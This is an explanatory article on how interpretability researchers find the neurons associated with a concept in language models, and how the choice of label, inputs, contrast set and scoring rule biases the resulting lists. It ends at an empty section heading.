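# Finding the neurons associated with a concept, and how the choice of label biases the result

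## What it means to search a model for the neurons of a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Much of its calculation runs through small units called neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of modest size used in many studies, has 458,752 of them. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how such networks arrive at their outputs, have long looked for the neurons associated with a given concept, such as arithmetic, French, or the `for` loop in Python. They usually pick a label for the concept, run texts that fit the label through the model, score every neuron by how strongly it is associated with those texts, and keep the neurons with the highest scores. They then name these neurons after the concept, for example "arithmetic neurons".

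The researcher chooses the label. A search for "arithmetic" produces a list of "arithmetic neurons", and a search of the same model for "digits" or "homework" might produce many of the same neurons under another name. The central question is how much of such a list reflects the model and how much reflects the choice of label.

### The anatomy of a neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this vector twice. First, an attention block adds information from other tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward layer, adds an output computed from that token's vector alone. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them per layer.

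Each neuron has two vectors of weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The input weights, K_i, determine when neuron i fires. The block takes the dot product of K_i with the incoming vector x, which is large when the two point the same way, and passes it through a nonlinear function σ that flattens low values to zero or close to it. The result is the neuron's activation:

H_i = σ(x · K_i)

The output weights, V_i, determine what the neuron contributes. The block multiplies each neuron's V_i by its activation, sums over all the neurons in the layer, and adds the total to the residual stream:

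y = Σ H_i V_i

A neuron with an activation of 3 therefore adds three times its output vector, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) write the block in this form, without bias terms, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron as a memory entry with a key K_i that the input may match and a value V_i stored under that key.

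V_i is the same for every text, so a researcher can inspect it without any input. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens' scores it raises. Rai and Yao (2024) did this for Llama2-7B in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* and found that neuron 7027 in layer 21 raises the scores of "+", "plus", "&" and "and", along with Chinese and Japanese words for "and".

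Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use a gated version of the block. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that a gated neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and its activation is the product σ(x · w_gate) (x · w_in). The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron adds its output vector with the sign flipped. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" only through negative activations, both in a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. A search that ranked neurons by highest activation would put this neuron near the bottom for both topics.

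Some studies instead use "neuron" for an entry of the block's output y or of the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single units, and no such step acts on the entries of y. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that preserves Llama 3.1 8B's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject ("the parents are" rather than "the parents is"). The set was about 100 times as large when they used entries of the MLP output as when they used hidden units. They count the same neuron separately at each token position, so their circuit of about 200 neurons may contain fewer than 200 distinct ones. Below, "neuron" means a hidden unit of the MLP block unless otherwise noted.

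### A query, a score and a cut-off

The search works much like a search engine. The label is the query, a score ranks the neurons, and a cut-off sets where the list ends.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, divides the scoring into two choices, which inputs to show the model and which rule to use to turn the resulting activations into one number per neuron. For the Python `for` loop in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code, Wilam scored all 147,456 neurons and kept the top 5%, or 7,373. Naganna and colleagues kept 200 neurons per layer for arithmetic. The model has no built-in cutoff for which neurons belong to a concept, so the researcher also has to choose how many to keep. That choice affects how to judge the agreement between two lists, because larger lists overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons share about 5% of their members.

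A neuron's score can be a simple yes or no. Rai and Yao searched Llama2-7B for "addition" neurons in three steps. First, they collected the neurons with the largest activations while the model worked through examples of arithmetic reasoning. Next, they discarded any neuron whose output vector didn't promote enough words from a short handwritten list ("add", "addition", "+", "sum", "plus"). Finally, they showed GPT-4 the tokens that each remaining neuron promotes and asked whether the neuron stood for addition. Eighteen neurons passed for addition and two for subtraction, out of 113 across seven concepts.

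The researchers' own idea of addition influences this search through the examples, the word list and the question to GPT-4. One of the eighteen addition neurons, number 10751 in layer 27, promotes "minus" and "-" as well as "plus" and "+", yet it is not one of the two subtraction neurons. The addition list alone does not show that this neuron also promotes subtraction tokens.

Other work starts from a neuron and compares possible names for it, which *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes as a central goal of the field. Naming is easy to confuse with searching, which compares neurons for a fixed label, because both pair a neuron with a word. A neuron can rank first out of 458,752 for "arithmetic" and still have a better name than "arithmetic". For example, Rai and Yao's search identified neuron 7027, which promotes "+" and "and" in three languages, as an addition neuron. Someone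 who had started from the neuron and read the same tokens might well have called it a neuron for "and".

### What "an arithmetic neuron" can mean

The phrase can stand for three different claims, and studies do not always make clear which one they intend.

The weakest claim about a neuron found in a search for arithmetic is that it responds to arithmetic, meaning that its activation is higher on sums than on some comparison text. Recording activations is enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that the neuron responds only to arithmetic. This requires testing a wide range of other texts, and it is never quite certain, since an untested kind of text might also activate the neuron. The third claim is that the model uses the neuron to do arithmetic, so that altering the neuron changes the model's answers. Testing this requires an intervention, because recorded activations can't show whether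 the model uses the neuron.

A neuron that responds to a concept may not be one the model uses to process it, and vice versa. DeepMind researchers found in 2018 that deleting the neurons in an image classifier that responded to a single class, such as cats, did little damage to its performance, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018). Rai and Yao worry that an active addition neuron from their own list may show only that addition has come up in the text, since a prompt that made the model recite arithmetic words without solving anything could also activate it.

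*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case. It estimated which neurons most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's predictions across ten million prompts. Seventeen neurons ranked among the most influential in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts, whatever the subject. Neurons like these may well matter when the model adds two numbers, but "arithmetic neuron" would be a poor name for them because they also influence predictions on other subjects.

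In the earlier work that Naganna and colleagues summarise, arithmetic neurons are selectively active during arithmetic, and removing them severely impairs arithmetic while leaving many other abilities "comparatively unaffected". This combined standard is stronger than the one most searches apply, though "comparatively" allows for some damage to the other abilities.

### Why any list is partial

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a text model has such neurons, a search for one of their meanings will find them without revealing their other meanings.

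Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Nick Cammarata, who launched OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that researchers had misread their own evidence. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that generalise from one pattern to related ones. On his account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron. He estimated that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee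 a complete account of what a neuron does, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Shone and Dunlap measured how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This is a narrower condition than firing on unrelated texts at different times, and they found it in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's meanings may therefore be easier to separate than people once feared, if one looks at what the neuron adds in each context.

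Searching by label, though, is hardly more reliable under Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car neuron than under the old one. A search for "cars" returns the neuron either way. The label "car neuron" leaves out the cats if the neuron is polysemantic, and is wrong if it detects V shapes. A researcher who tested only pictures of cars would not discover the mistake.

The other difficulty is that a concept can be spread over many neurons. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that together make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". To see how much each neuron contributes, alone and with the others, they switched off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are influential almost everywhere, and then removed every combination of the six. They measured the effect of each removal as KL divergence, which is zero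 when the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they shift.

| Members of the "an" group left in place | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest one alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons, even the strongest, has almost no effect because the others compensate. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. In another group, however, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

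Small groups like these may also be the easy cases. Shilov and colleagues capped their groups at 128 neurons, and on 10.3% of new prompts they found a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On the other prompts, either the calculation involves more than 128 neurons or the method missed the group. Facts also seem to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A list with a fixed cut-off will tend to include some of the neurons behind a concept and omit others with a similar role.

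### Neurons or learned features

Because of these difficulties, much of the field switched from searching neurons to searching learned features, most often those of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning even where the neurons do not.

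Learned features put a layer of approximation between the researcher and the model. Arora and colleagues point out that the activations rebuilt from these features never match the originals exactly, and that the features also have mixed meanings. They also found that, with a better method for estimating each unit's influence, circuits made of neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits made of features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. Wilam takes no side on which unit is better, but values neurons because they are part of the model, so a researcher can remove them, or read them again at another stage of training, without training anything new.

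A dictionary of features can reveal concepts that nobody thought to name. But a researcher who searches it for "arithmetic" still has to choose a label, a score and a cut-off.

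## Turning a label into test inputs

To search for arithmetic neurons, a researcher represents the label "arithmetic" with inputs such as "6+8=" and records the activations they produce. The search can also pick out neurons that respond to other features these inputs share, such as being short or ending in an equals sign. The results therefore depend on the target set, the contrast set, the token at which the researcher reads the activations, and the method of averaging them.

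### The target set

"Arithmetic" could mean bare sums, word problems or calculations in Python. Naganna and colleagues used all three and searched for neurons separately with each. Their prompts still covered only the four basic operations, with answers from 0 to 999, which Llama-3 can write as a single token. They also kept only the problems that the model answered correctly. That filter suits a study of successful calculation, but it would miss a neuron that is active mainly when the model gets a calculation wrong.

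Models also do arithmetic in tasks that a researcher might not think to test. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get 14 and converts 14 to February. The researchers traced ordinary addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and 16 of these are also used for the month questions.

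Shilov and colleagues later tested whether a method that needs less compute could find the same neurons, using 256 prompts of each kind. Its 40 highest-scoring neurons included 14 of the 15 known neurons for weekdays and 13 of the 16 for months, but only 17 of the 28 for plain addition. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because a list of 40 allows more wrong picks when there are 15 neurons to find than when there are 28. Still, plain sums are the obvious inputs for the label "arithmetic", and a search based on them missed 11 of the 28 neurons.

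### The contrast set

Suppose a researcher compares sums with poems. The sums contain digits, symbols and a calculation, which poems usually lack, so a neuron that fires on any digit will score highly and be listed as an arithmetic neuron. If the researcher compares the same sums with dates and prices, digit neurons fire on both sets and no longer score highly. The two searches find different neurons even though they use the same label and target set.

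This example is hypothetical, but *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) reports a related measurement on the model GPT-J. The study ranked 4,096 units (entries of the MLP block's output, not hidden units) by their effect on the model's answer and compared the top 400 across tasks. Arithmetic shared 22–23% of its top units with a task that only required retrieving a number, and 9–10% with factual questions. About 10% would be expected by chance. Discarding units that also rank highly on the contrast task would therefore remove more than a fifth of the arithmetic list if the contrast were number retrieval, but no more than expected by chance if it were factual questions.

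A contrast set can also remove too many neurons. Dates are a good contrast if the text only mentions them, as in "the meeting is on 6 August". If the set includes questions like "what month is six months after August?", the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found will be active for both sets of inputs, and the search will discard real addition neurons along with the digit neurons.

Something similar may have happened in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which compared hard additions and subtractions with easy ones to find units for mathematical reasoning. The contrast comes from brain imaging, where it picks out regions that respond to difficulty in many kinds of task. A unit that contributes equally to hard and easy problems cancels out in this comparison. Removing the top 1% of units lowered scores on mathematical benchmarks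 no more than removing random units did. The units were outputs of whole transformer blocks, so the choice of unit may also have contributed.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, show how much a contrast can help. They scored individual weights, rather than neurons, on school maths problems. Removing the highest-scoring weights destroyed the models' ability to do maths and everything else. They then kept the weights that also scored highly on reading comprehension or general-knowledge questions, and removed only the rest. The models still lost their ability to do maths, but their other abilities declined only about as much as when random weights were removed. The general-knowledge questions include some maths, so using them as a contrast may have left a few maths weights in place.

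Some studies use the rest of the dataset as the contrast set. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), the contrast set for each concept is every input with a different label. Adding a new concept to such a dataset can therefore change the scores for all the old ones.

The most controlled contrasts use minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical versions. For arithmetic, a pair might be "6+8=" and "6, 8,".

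A concept can look easier to detect than it is if the contrast texts differ from the target texts in other ways too. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect 17 concepts from the internal states of three models. For seven concepts, such as hedging, Agarwal made the contrast texts by rewriting the target passages without the words that signal the concept. For the other ten, the contrast texts came from different sources than the target passages. Detection was nearly perfect for six concepts, all with contrasts from different sources, and close to guessing for five, all with rewritten contrasts. Agarwal attributes the failures to how the models represent those concepts. The concepts do differ in difficulty, but the classifier may have done well on the first six partly by telling the sources apart.

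### Which token to read

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher has to choose which activations to use. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), the usual options are the last token, the token that contains the answer, the token that names the concept, or an average over all tokens.

For "6+8=", reading at the "6" would mostly show how the model handles a digit, because the model has not yet processed the plus sign. Naganna et al. and Feucht et al. both read at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Naganna et al. chose this token because it was the first at which a simple classifier could reliably read the answer from the model's internal state.

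Reading activations one token later can be badly misleading. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, had a vision-language model choose one of four emotions for a picture, and trained a classifier to predict the emotion from the model's internal state. In the first layer, the classifier was at chance (25%) at the last token of the prompt but reached 66% at the first token of the answer, because that token was the answer the model had just given. Similarly, a search that read activations at the "14" in "6+8=14" would pick up neurons that respond to the token "14" whether or not it is the result of an addition.

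The token's identity matters because many neurons respond to little else. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model that fire on one token or a few closely related ones, such as "school", "School" and "schools". If every sum ends in "=" and every poem ends in a full stop, a detector for "=" will separate the two sets perfectly. The paper also found neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text, especially in smaller models. Such neurons can get onto the list if the sums are five tokens long and the poems are fifty.

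### How to average

Averaging over all the tokens avoids having to pick one but weakens any signal that appears on only a few of them. Taking the maximum preserves brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares these options with using the last token to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

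In Agarwal's comparison of 19 methods, using the last token scored 0.764 on average and the best method scored 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was 0.04 to 0.11 for concepts of medium difficulty. These results are for whole internal states. Single neurons may be more sensitive to the choice of method, since averaging over tokens almost erases the signal from a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred.

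Averages can also differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. Voita and colleagues excluded the special token that marks the beginning of a text, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. If included, that token supplies one of the five values averaged for a five-token prompt, but one of 200 for a 200-token poem.

The researcher then averages again, over prompts, which can hide specialised neurons. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only when both numbers being added are even. This happens in about a quarter of sums with randomly chosen numbers, so the average understates how strongly the neuron responds. Like the "John" neuron, it also works through negative activations, so a ranking by highest activation would miss it even if the prompts used only even numbers.

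### Templates, real text and generated prompts

Many studies write their inputs from a template, a fixed sentence with slots to fill, such as "What is _ plus _?". Templates are easy to control, but everything outside the slots stays the same, so the result may hold only for that wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the connections between components that GPT-2 small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and the important connections overlapped substantially within each group but barely between groups. A researcher who had used templates from only one group would have had no sign that the other existed. The study examined connections rather than neurons, but there is little reason to assume that lists of neurons don't also depend on the template.

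Samples of real text are more varied, but the researcher doesn't control what varies. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, that appeared to have three different meanings depending on whether the sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia or books. The paper attributes this partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences. Similarly, real passages containing sums might come mostly from homework sites, so the search could return neurons that respond to homework rather than to sums.

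Researchers can also have a language model write the inputs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses stories generated by GPT-5 for both the target and the contrast set. This produces varied text quickly, but the model determines much of what varies.

A fourth approach is to list everything that should vary, decide how often each variation should appear, and then generate prompts to match. Wilam did this for Python, in the most detailed attempt so far to measure how much a list of neurons depends on the inputs used to find them.

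### Wilam's three sets of prompts

Wilam took 253,398 public Python files and measured how often each kind of name, nesting and neighbouring statement occurs in them. A program then generated prompts at those rates for 188 elements of Python and recorded every choice it made. Each element has three sets of prompts, which for the `for` loop are as follows:

- **Set A** contains real `for` loops in varied surroundings. It is the target set.
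- **Set B** contains the word `for` where it does not start a loop, for example in a comment, a string or a longer name. It is the contrast set.
- **Set C** contains ordinary Python code, chosen without regard to `for`. It shows how each neuron normally behaves, and all the elements share it.

Wilam reads every neuron at the `for` token. Since A and B both contain that token, a neuron that only detects the word "for" should respond about equally to both. For arithmetic, the equivalent of set B would be digits and plus signs outside a calculation, as in phone numbers or "C++".

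A raw difference between A and B would favour neurons whose activations are large in general. Wilam therefore converts each activation x to a standard scale,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C. The neuron's score is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. Suppose a neuron averages 4.2 on loops and 3.2 on the other uses of "for". If its activation normally varies by 0.5, its score is 2, which is a large response. If it normally varies by 10, its score is 0.1. Wilam calculates μ and σ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it is, because neurons behave differently in different places.

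The scores of all the neurons together form the loop's profile, and the top 5% form its list.

OpenCoder-1.5B, the model under study, processes text from left to right, so its activations at `for` depend only on that token and the code before it, not on the body of the loop. A and B therefore differ mostly in whether the earlier code places the token at the start of a statement or inside a comment or string. A neuron that tracks this difference would score highly for `for`, `while` and `if` alike, so a high score need not mean that the neuron is specific to `for`. This could help explain why neurons on the `for` list tend to be on many other elements' lists too.

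### How stable the profiles are

To measure noise, Wilam generated all the prompts twice, keeping the basic forms of each element and redrawing the surroundings. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit. A change to the method that moves a profile by one unit has about as much effect as redrawing the surroundings.

The two profiles agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means that they have the same shape. However, even a network with random weights scored 0.71. The lists of neurons distinguish the trained model from the untrained one better. The lists from the two draws shared 87% of their neurons for the trained model's `for` loop, compared with only 28% for the untrained network.

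Two null checks test whether chance differences between prompts could produce a profile. One shuffles the prompts between A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Wilam ran both on 31 elements, and all of them passed. The real profiles were typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles, and 12.8 times as large as that of the split-half profiles. Chance differences therefore can't account for the real profiles. But both checks would also pass if the profiles came from a systematic difference between A and B other than the loop.

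Wilam found such differences in the mix of neighbouring statements, which was supposed to be the same in both sets. For all eight elements where this applied, the mix differed by more than the design allowed. Correcting the mix moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 noise units and that of `with` by 5.50. The `for` list stayed the same to within noise, but the `with` list kept only 77% of its neurons.

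The mix of surroundings matters too. Reweighting the recorded factors, without adding or removing any, moved profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only four of the 188 elements moved by less than one unit. By contrast, about 56 prompts were typically enough to get almost the same profile as all 720 in a set. A researcher with a few dozen prompts may therefore gain more from reconsidering what they contain than from writing more of the same.

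The noise unit is somewhat small because both draws use the same basic forms of each element. New forms would probably have shifted the profiles more, which would make the noise unit larger and the 2.34 figure smaller.

The baseline also affects which neurons are selected. When Wilam merged some of the 20 kinds of position, the new lists shared a median of 73–87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on which kinds were merged. For most elements, merging changed the list more than redrawing the prompts did.

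### One word, several lists

Python also uses `for` inside comprehensions, which build a list in one line, as in `[x*2 for x in items]`. Wilam made separate prompts for this use and compared the lists of neurons.

| Lists compared | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two random lists of the same size | 5% |
| `for` as a loop and `for` in a comprehension | 25–27% |
| Indented `for` loops and unindented ones | 49% |
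| `for` loops, with the surroundings drawn twice | 87% |

A search for "`for` neurons" would return quite different lists depending on which use of `for` the researcher meant. Even indentation matters, because the model has separate tokens for indented and unindented `for`.

### Whether the neurons matter to the model

Wilam also tested whether the model uses the neurons on these lists. For 16 elements, Python's grammar dictates a particular next token, such as the colon after `try`. Wilam set the listed neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting that token, compared with zeroing random sets of the same size. At the end of the main training run, the median extra loss was 0.40 nats, so the probability of the correct token was about a third lower than with a random set. The loss increase was above the random average for 14 of the 16 elements. For `try`, the extra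 loss was 5.95 nats, enough to reduce a probability of nearly 1 to about 0.003.

So the lists contain neurons that the model relies on, but this test can't show which baseline is right. The median damage rose to 0.73 nats with a single baseline for all positions. Wilam's explanation is that the cruder baseline lets in neurons that are large only because of position in the text, and removing large neurons does more damage.

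The lists also change as training continues, so each one describes only one version of a model. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found that the lists for all 169 elements studied were still changing at the last checkpoint, after two trillion tokens. Neurons listed at 84 billion tokens were no more important to the final model than a random set.

All these results come from one model and one programming language. OpenCoder's training data is not public, so the rates for "ordinary" code come from other Python files. The model also learned from 606 other programming languages. Wilam did not test whether generated prompts give the same results as real code, or whether reading a different token changes the results.

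Wilam argues that the method would also work for ordinary language, but it would need a reliable way to tell when a word or symbol has the role being studied. In Python, a parser determines whether `for` starts a loop. For arithmetic, someone would have to decide whether "12/5" is a division, a fraction or a date.

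## Ranking neurons by how they respond

Different scoring rules, applied to the same activations, can put entirely different neurons at the top of the list. Take an invented model with four neurons, tested on equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and other prompts:

- A averages 9.0 on arithmetic and 8.9 elsewhere, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5.
- B averages 6.0 and 3.0, with a spread of 6.
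- C averages 1.2 and 0.2, with a spread of 0.25.
- D outputs 5.0 on a fifth of the arithmetic prompts and zero on everything else.

| Neuron | Average on arithmetic | Difference of means | Standardised difference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9.0** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| B | 6.0 | **3.0** | 0.5 | 55% |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 | **4.0** | 56% |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | **100%** |

Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that occur on arithmetic prompts. Here a neuron counts as firing when its activation is above zero, and the activations of A, B and C follow bell curves.

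Each column ranks a different neuron first. A is always active. B is more active on arithmetic on average, but it varies so much that a single activation is weak evidence of whether a prompt is arithmetic. C separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. D fires only on arithmetic prompts but misses four-fifths of them, perhaps because it detects only multiplication.

### Averages and differences

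The simplest score is the neuron's average activation on the target set, μ_T. It doesn't use the contrast set, so neurons that are active on everything, such as A, rank highest. Some researchers use the highest single activation instead. That would favour B, whose activation exceeds 9 on about 31% of arithmetic prompts.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) ranked units in GPT-2 by raw activation, once for positive film reviews and once for negative ones. The units are entries of a layer's output, not hidden units. More than 60% of the units in the top 30% for one label were also in the top 30% for the other, about twice the share expected by chance. The paper attributes this overlap to polysemantic units, but units like A, which have high activations on any text, would produce the same overlap.

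Ranking units by raw activation can still be useful. In the same study, zeroing the top 30% of units by raw activation for an emotion lowered GPT-2's accuracy at recognising that emotion by 59 to 88 percentage points. With units chosen by difference of means, the change ranged from an 82-point loss to a 4.5-point gain. Zeroing the raw-activation units also lowered accuracy on the other emotions, by 1 to 30 points. Part of the effect may be due to the size of the activations, since zeroing a large activation changes the model a lot whatever the unit responds to.

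The difference of means brings in the contrast set:

s = μ_T − μ_C

where μ_C is the neuron's average on the contrast set. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this rule "Probeless", because it needs no trained classifier (a "probe"). They take the absolute value, so a neuron that goes quiet on arithmetic can rank highly too. The subtraction removes A from contention. But the rule ignores how much each neuron's activations normally vary, so B still beats C.

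Dividing by the spread corrects for this:

d = (μ_T − μ_C) / s_p

where s_p is the standard deviation within the two sets, pooled. This is Cohen's d, and Zhou used it as one of several scores for emotion neurons. Wilam's score for Python neurons works similarly, but takes the spread from ordinary code. Two other popular scores are the same rule under different names. For a yes-or-no label, the correlation between activation and label puts neurons in the same order as d, and so does the F-statistic if one ignores the sign.

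The standardised difference also has weaknesses. D's activations on arithmetic are either 0 or 5, and this variation increases the spread that the difference is divided by, so D scores only 0.7. A neuron that barely activates can also get a very high score. If its average activation rises from 0.001 to 0.002 with a spread of 0.0001, d is 10, even though the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless its output weights are very large.

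### Neurons as detectors

Another family of scores treats each neuron as a detector that is either on or off. Two numbers then describe how well it detects the label:

precision = arithmetic prompts on which it fires / all prompts on which it fires

recall = arithmetic prompts on which it fires / all arithmetic prompts

D has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. C's precision and recall depend on the threshold. At a threshold of zero, its precision is only 56%, because C is slightly above zero on most other prompts. At 0.7, halfway between its two averages, its precision and recall are both about 98%.

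Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use precision and recall to compare what a neuron responds to with the category the researcher searched for. They describe two neurons in Pythia 6.9B that don't match any standard grammatical category. A search for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision, which fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. A search for verbs in general found one with high precision but low recall, which fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

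Intersection over union (IoU) combines both kinds of error in one number:

IoU = prompts that are arithmetic and on which it fires / prompts that are arithmetic or on which it fires

D scores 0.2 because it misses so much. C scores 0.56 at a threshold of zero and 0.96 at 0.7. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks neurons in the same order as IoU. Both measures need a threshold, which researchers often set at a high percentile of each neuron's activations.

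Average precision avoids choosing one. It sorts the inputs by activation, moves the threshold down the sorted list, and averages the precision along the way, weighting each step by how much the recall R rises:

AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) P_n

C gets nearly 1 and D gets 0.6, so average precision puts C first although precision at a fixed threshold puts D first.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, introduced this score for transformers. They took each unit's highest activation in a sentence and tested how well it picked out sentences containing a given concept. The units came from the MLP's hidden layer and three other kinds of layer. They tested 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences containing the concept and 100 to 1,000 contrast sentences without it. For 1,344 concepts, the contrast sentences lacked the keyword. For the other 297, they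 contained the same word in another sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder rather than a musical pitch.

In GPT-2 large, 202 of the 1,344 easier concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997. Only 10 of the 297 harder ones had a unit above even the lower threshold of 0.985. Many of the units that scored well on the easier concepts probably detect a word rather than a meaning. Without the harder contrast, a score of 0.997 would look like proof that a unit detects the concept.

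A high average precision is also weaker evidence when there are few inputs. *Psychological Concept Neurons* applies the score to 60 questionnaire statements, divided among five personality traits. Each trait has only about a dozen positive examples, so a neuron's score can shift noticeably if a few statements change places in the ranking.

A related score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a random target input activates the neuron more than a random contrast input. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses it for neurons in protein language models, and replaces it with 1 − AUC for neurons whose activations are mostly negative. A similar correction would also help find the "John" neuron in Llama.

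### Rare concepts

Half the prompts in the invented example are arithmetic, but in ordinary text perhaps one passage in a hundred is. With its threshold at 0.7, neuron C fires on 98% of arithmetic and 2.3% of everything else. At those rates, if one passage in a hundred is arithmetic, fewer than a third of C's firings are on arithmetic, even though its difference of means, d and AUC are unchanged.

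Gurnee and colleagues tested a neuron that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But in the raw text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its firings. The rest were on section titles, which are rare enough that random sampling had almost missed them.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness. They took neurons with a known correct label and damaged the label, either by deleting half of its positive examples at random or by adding an equal number of false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

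Most of the 18 failed at least one test. Precision doesn't fall when the label becomes too broad, since a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats has perfect precision for "animal". Recall doesn't fall when the label becomes too narrow, since the same neuron fires on every dog and so has perfect recall for "dog". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap these two names, because they measure how well the label predicts the neuron.) The difference of means also often failed with narrow labels, because moving half of a rare concept's examples into a huge contrast set barely changes that set's average.

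These biases also affect searches. A search for "animal" neurons by precision can return neurons that respond only to dogs, and a search for "dog" neurons by difference of means can return neurons that respond to pets in general.

Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and a version of average precision that uses the label to predict the neuron all passed. Suau and colleagues instead use the neuron to predict the label. Their version passed on real neurons and failed only in an idealised case where exactly half the inputs had the label.

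Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well each score distinguished right from wrong labels for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the difference of means 0.70 and Suau and colleagues' version of average precision 0.69. This test pools scores across many labels, so it differs slightly from ranking neurons for a single label. Still, the results support using the standardised difference, d, rather than the plain one, since correlation ranks neurons in the same order as d when the label is fixed.

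### Entropy across several labels

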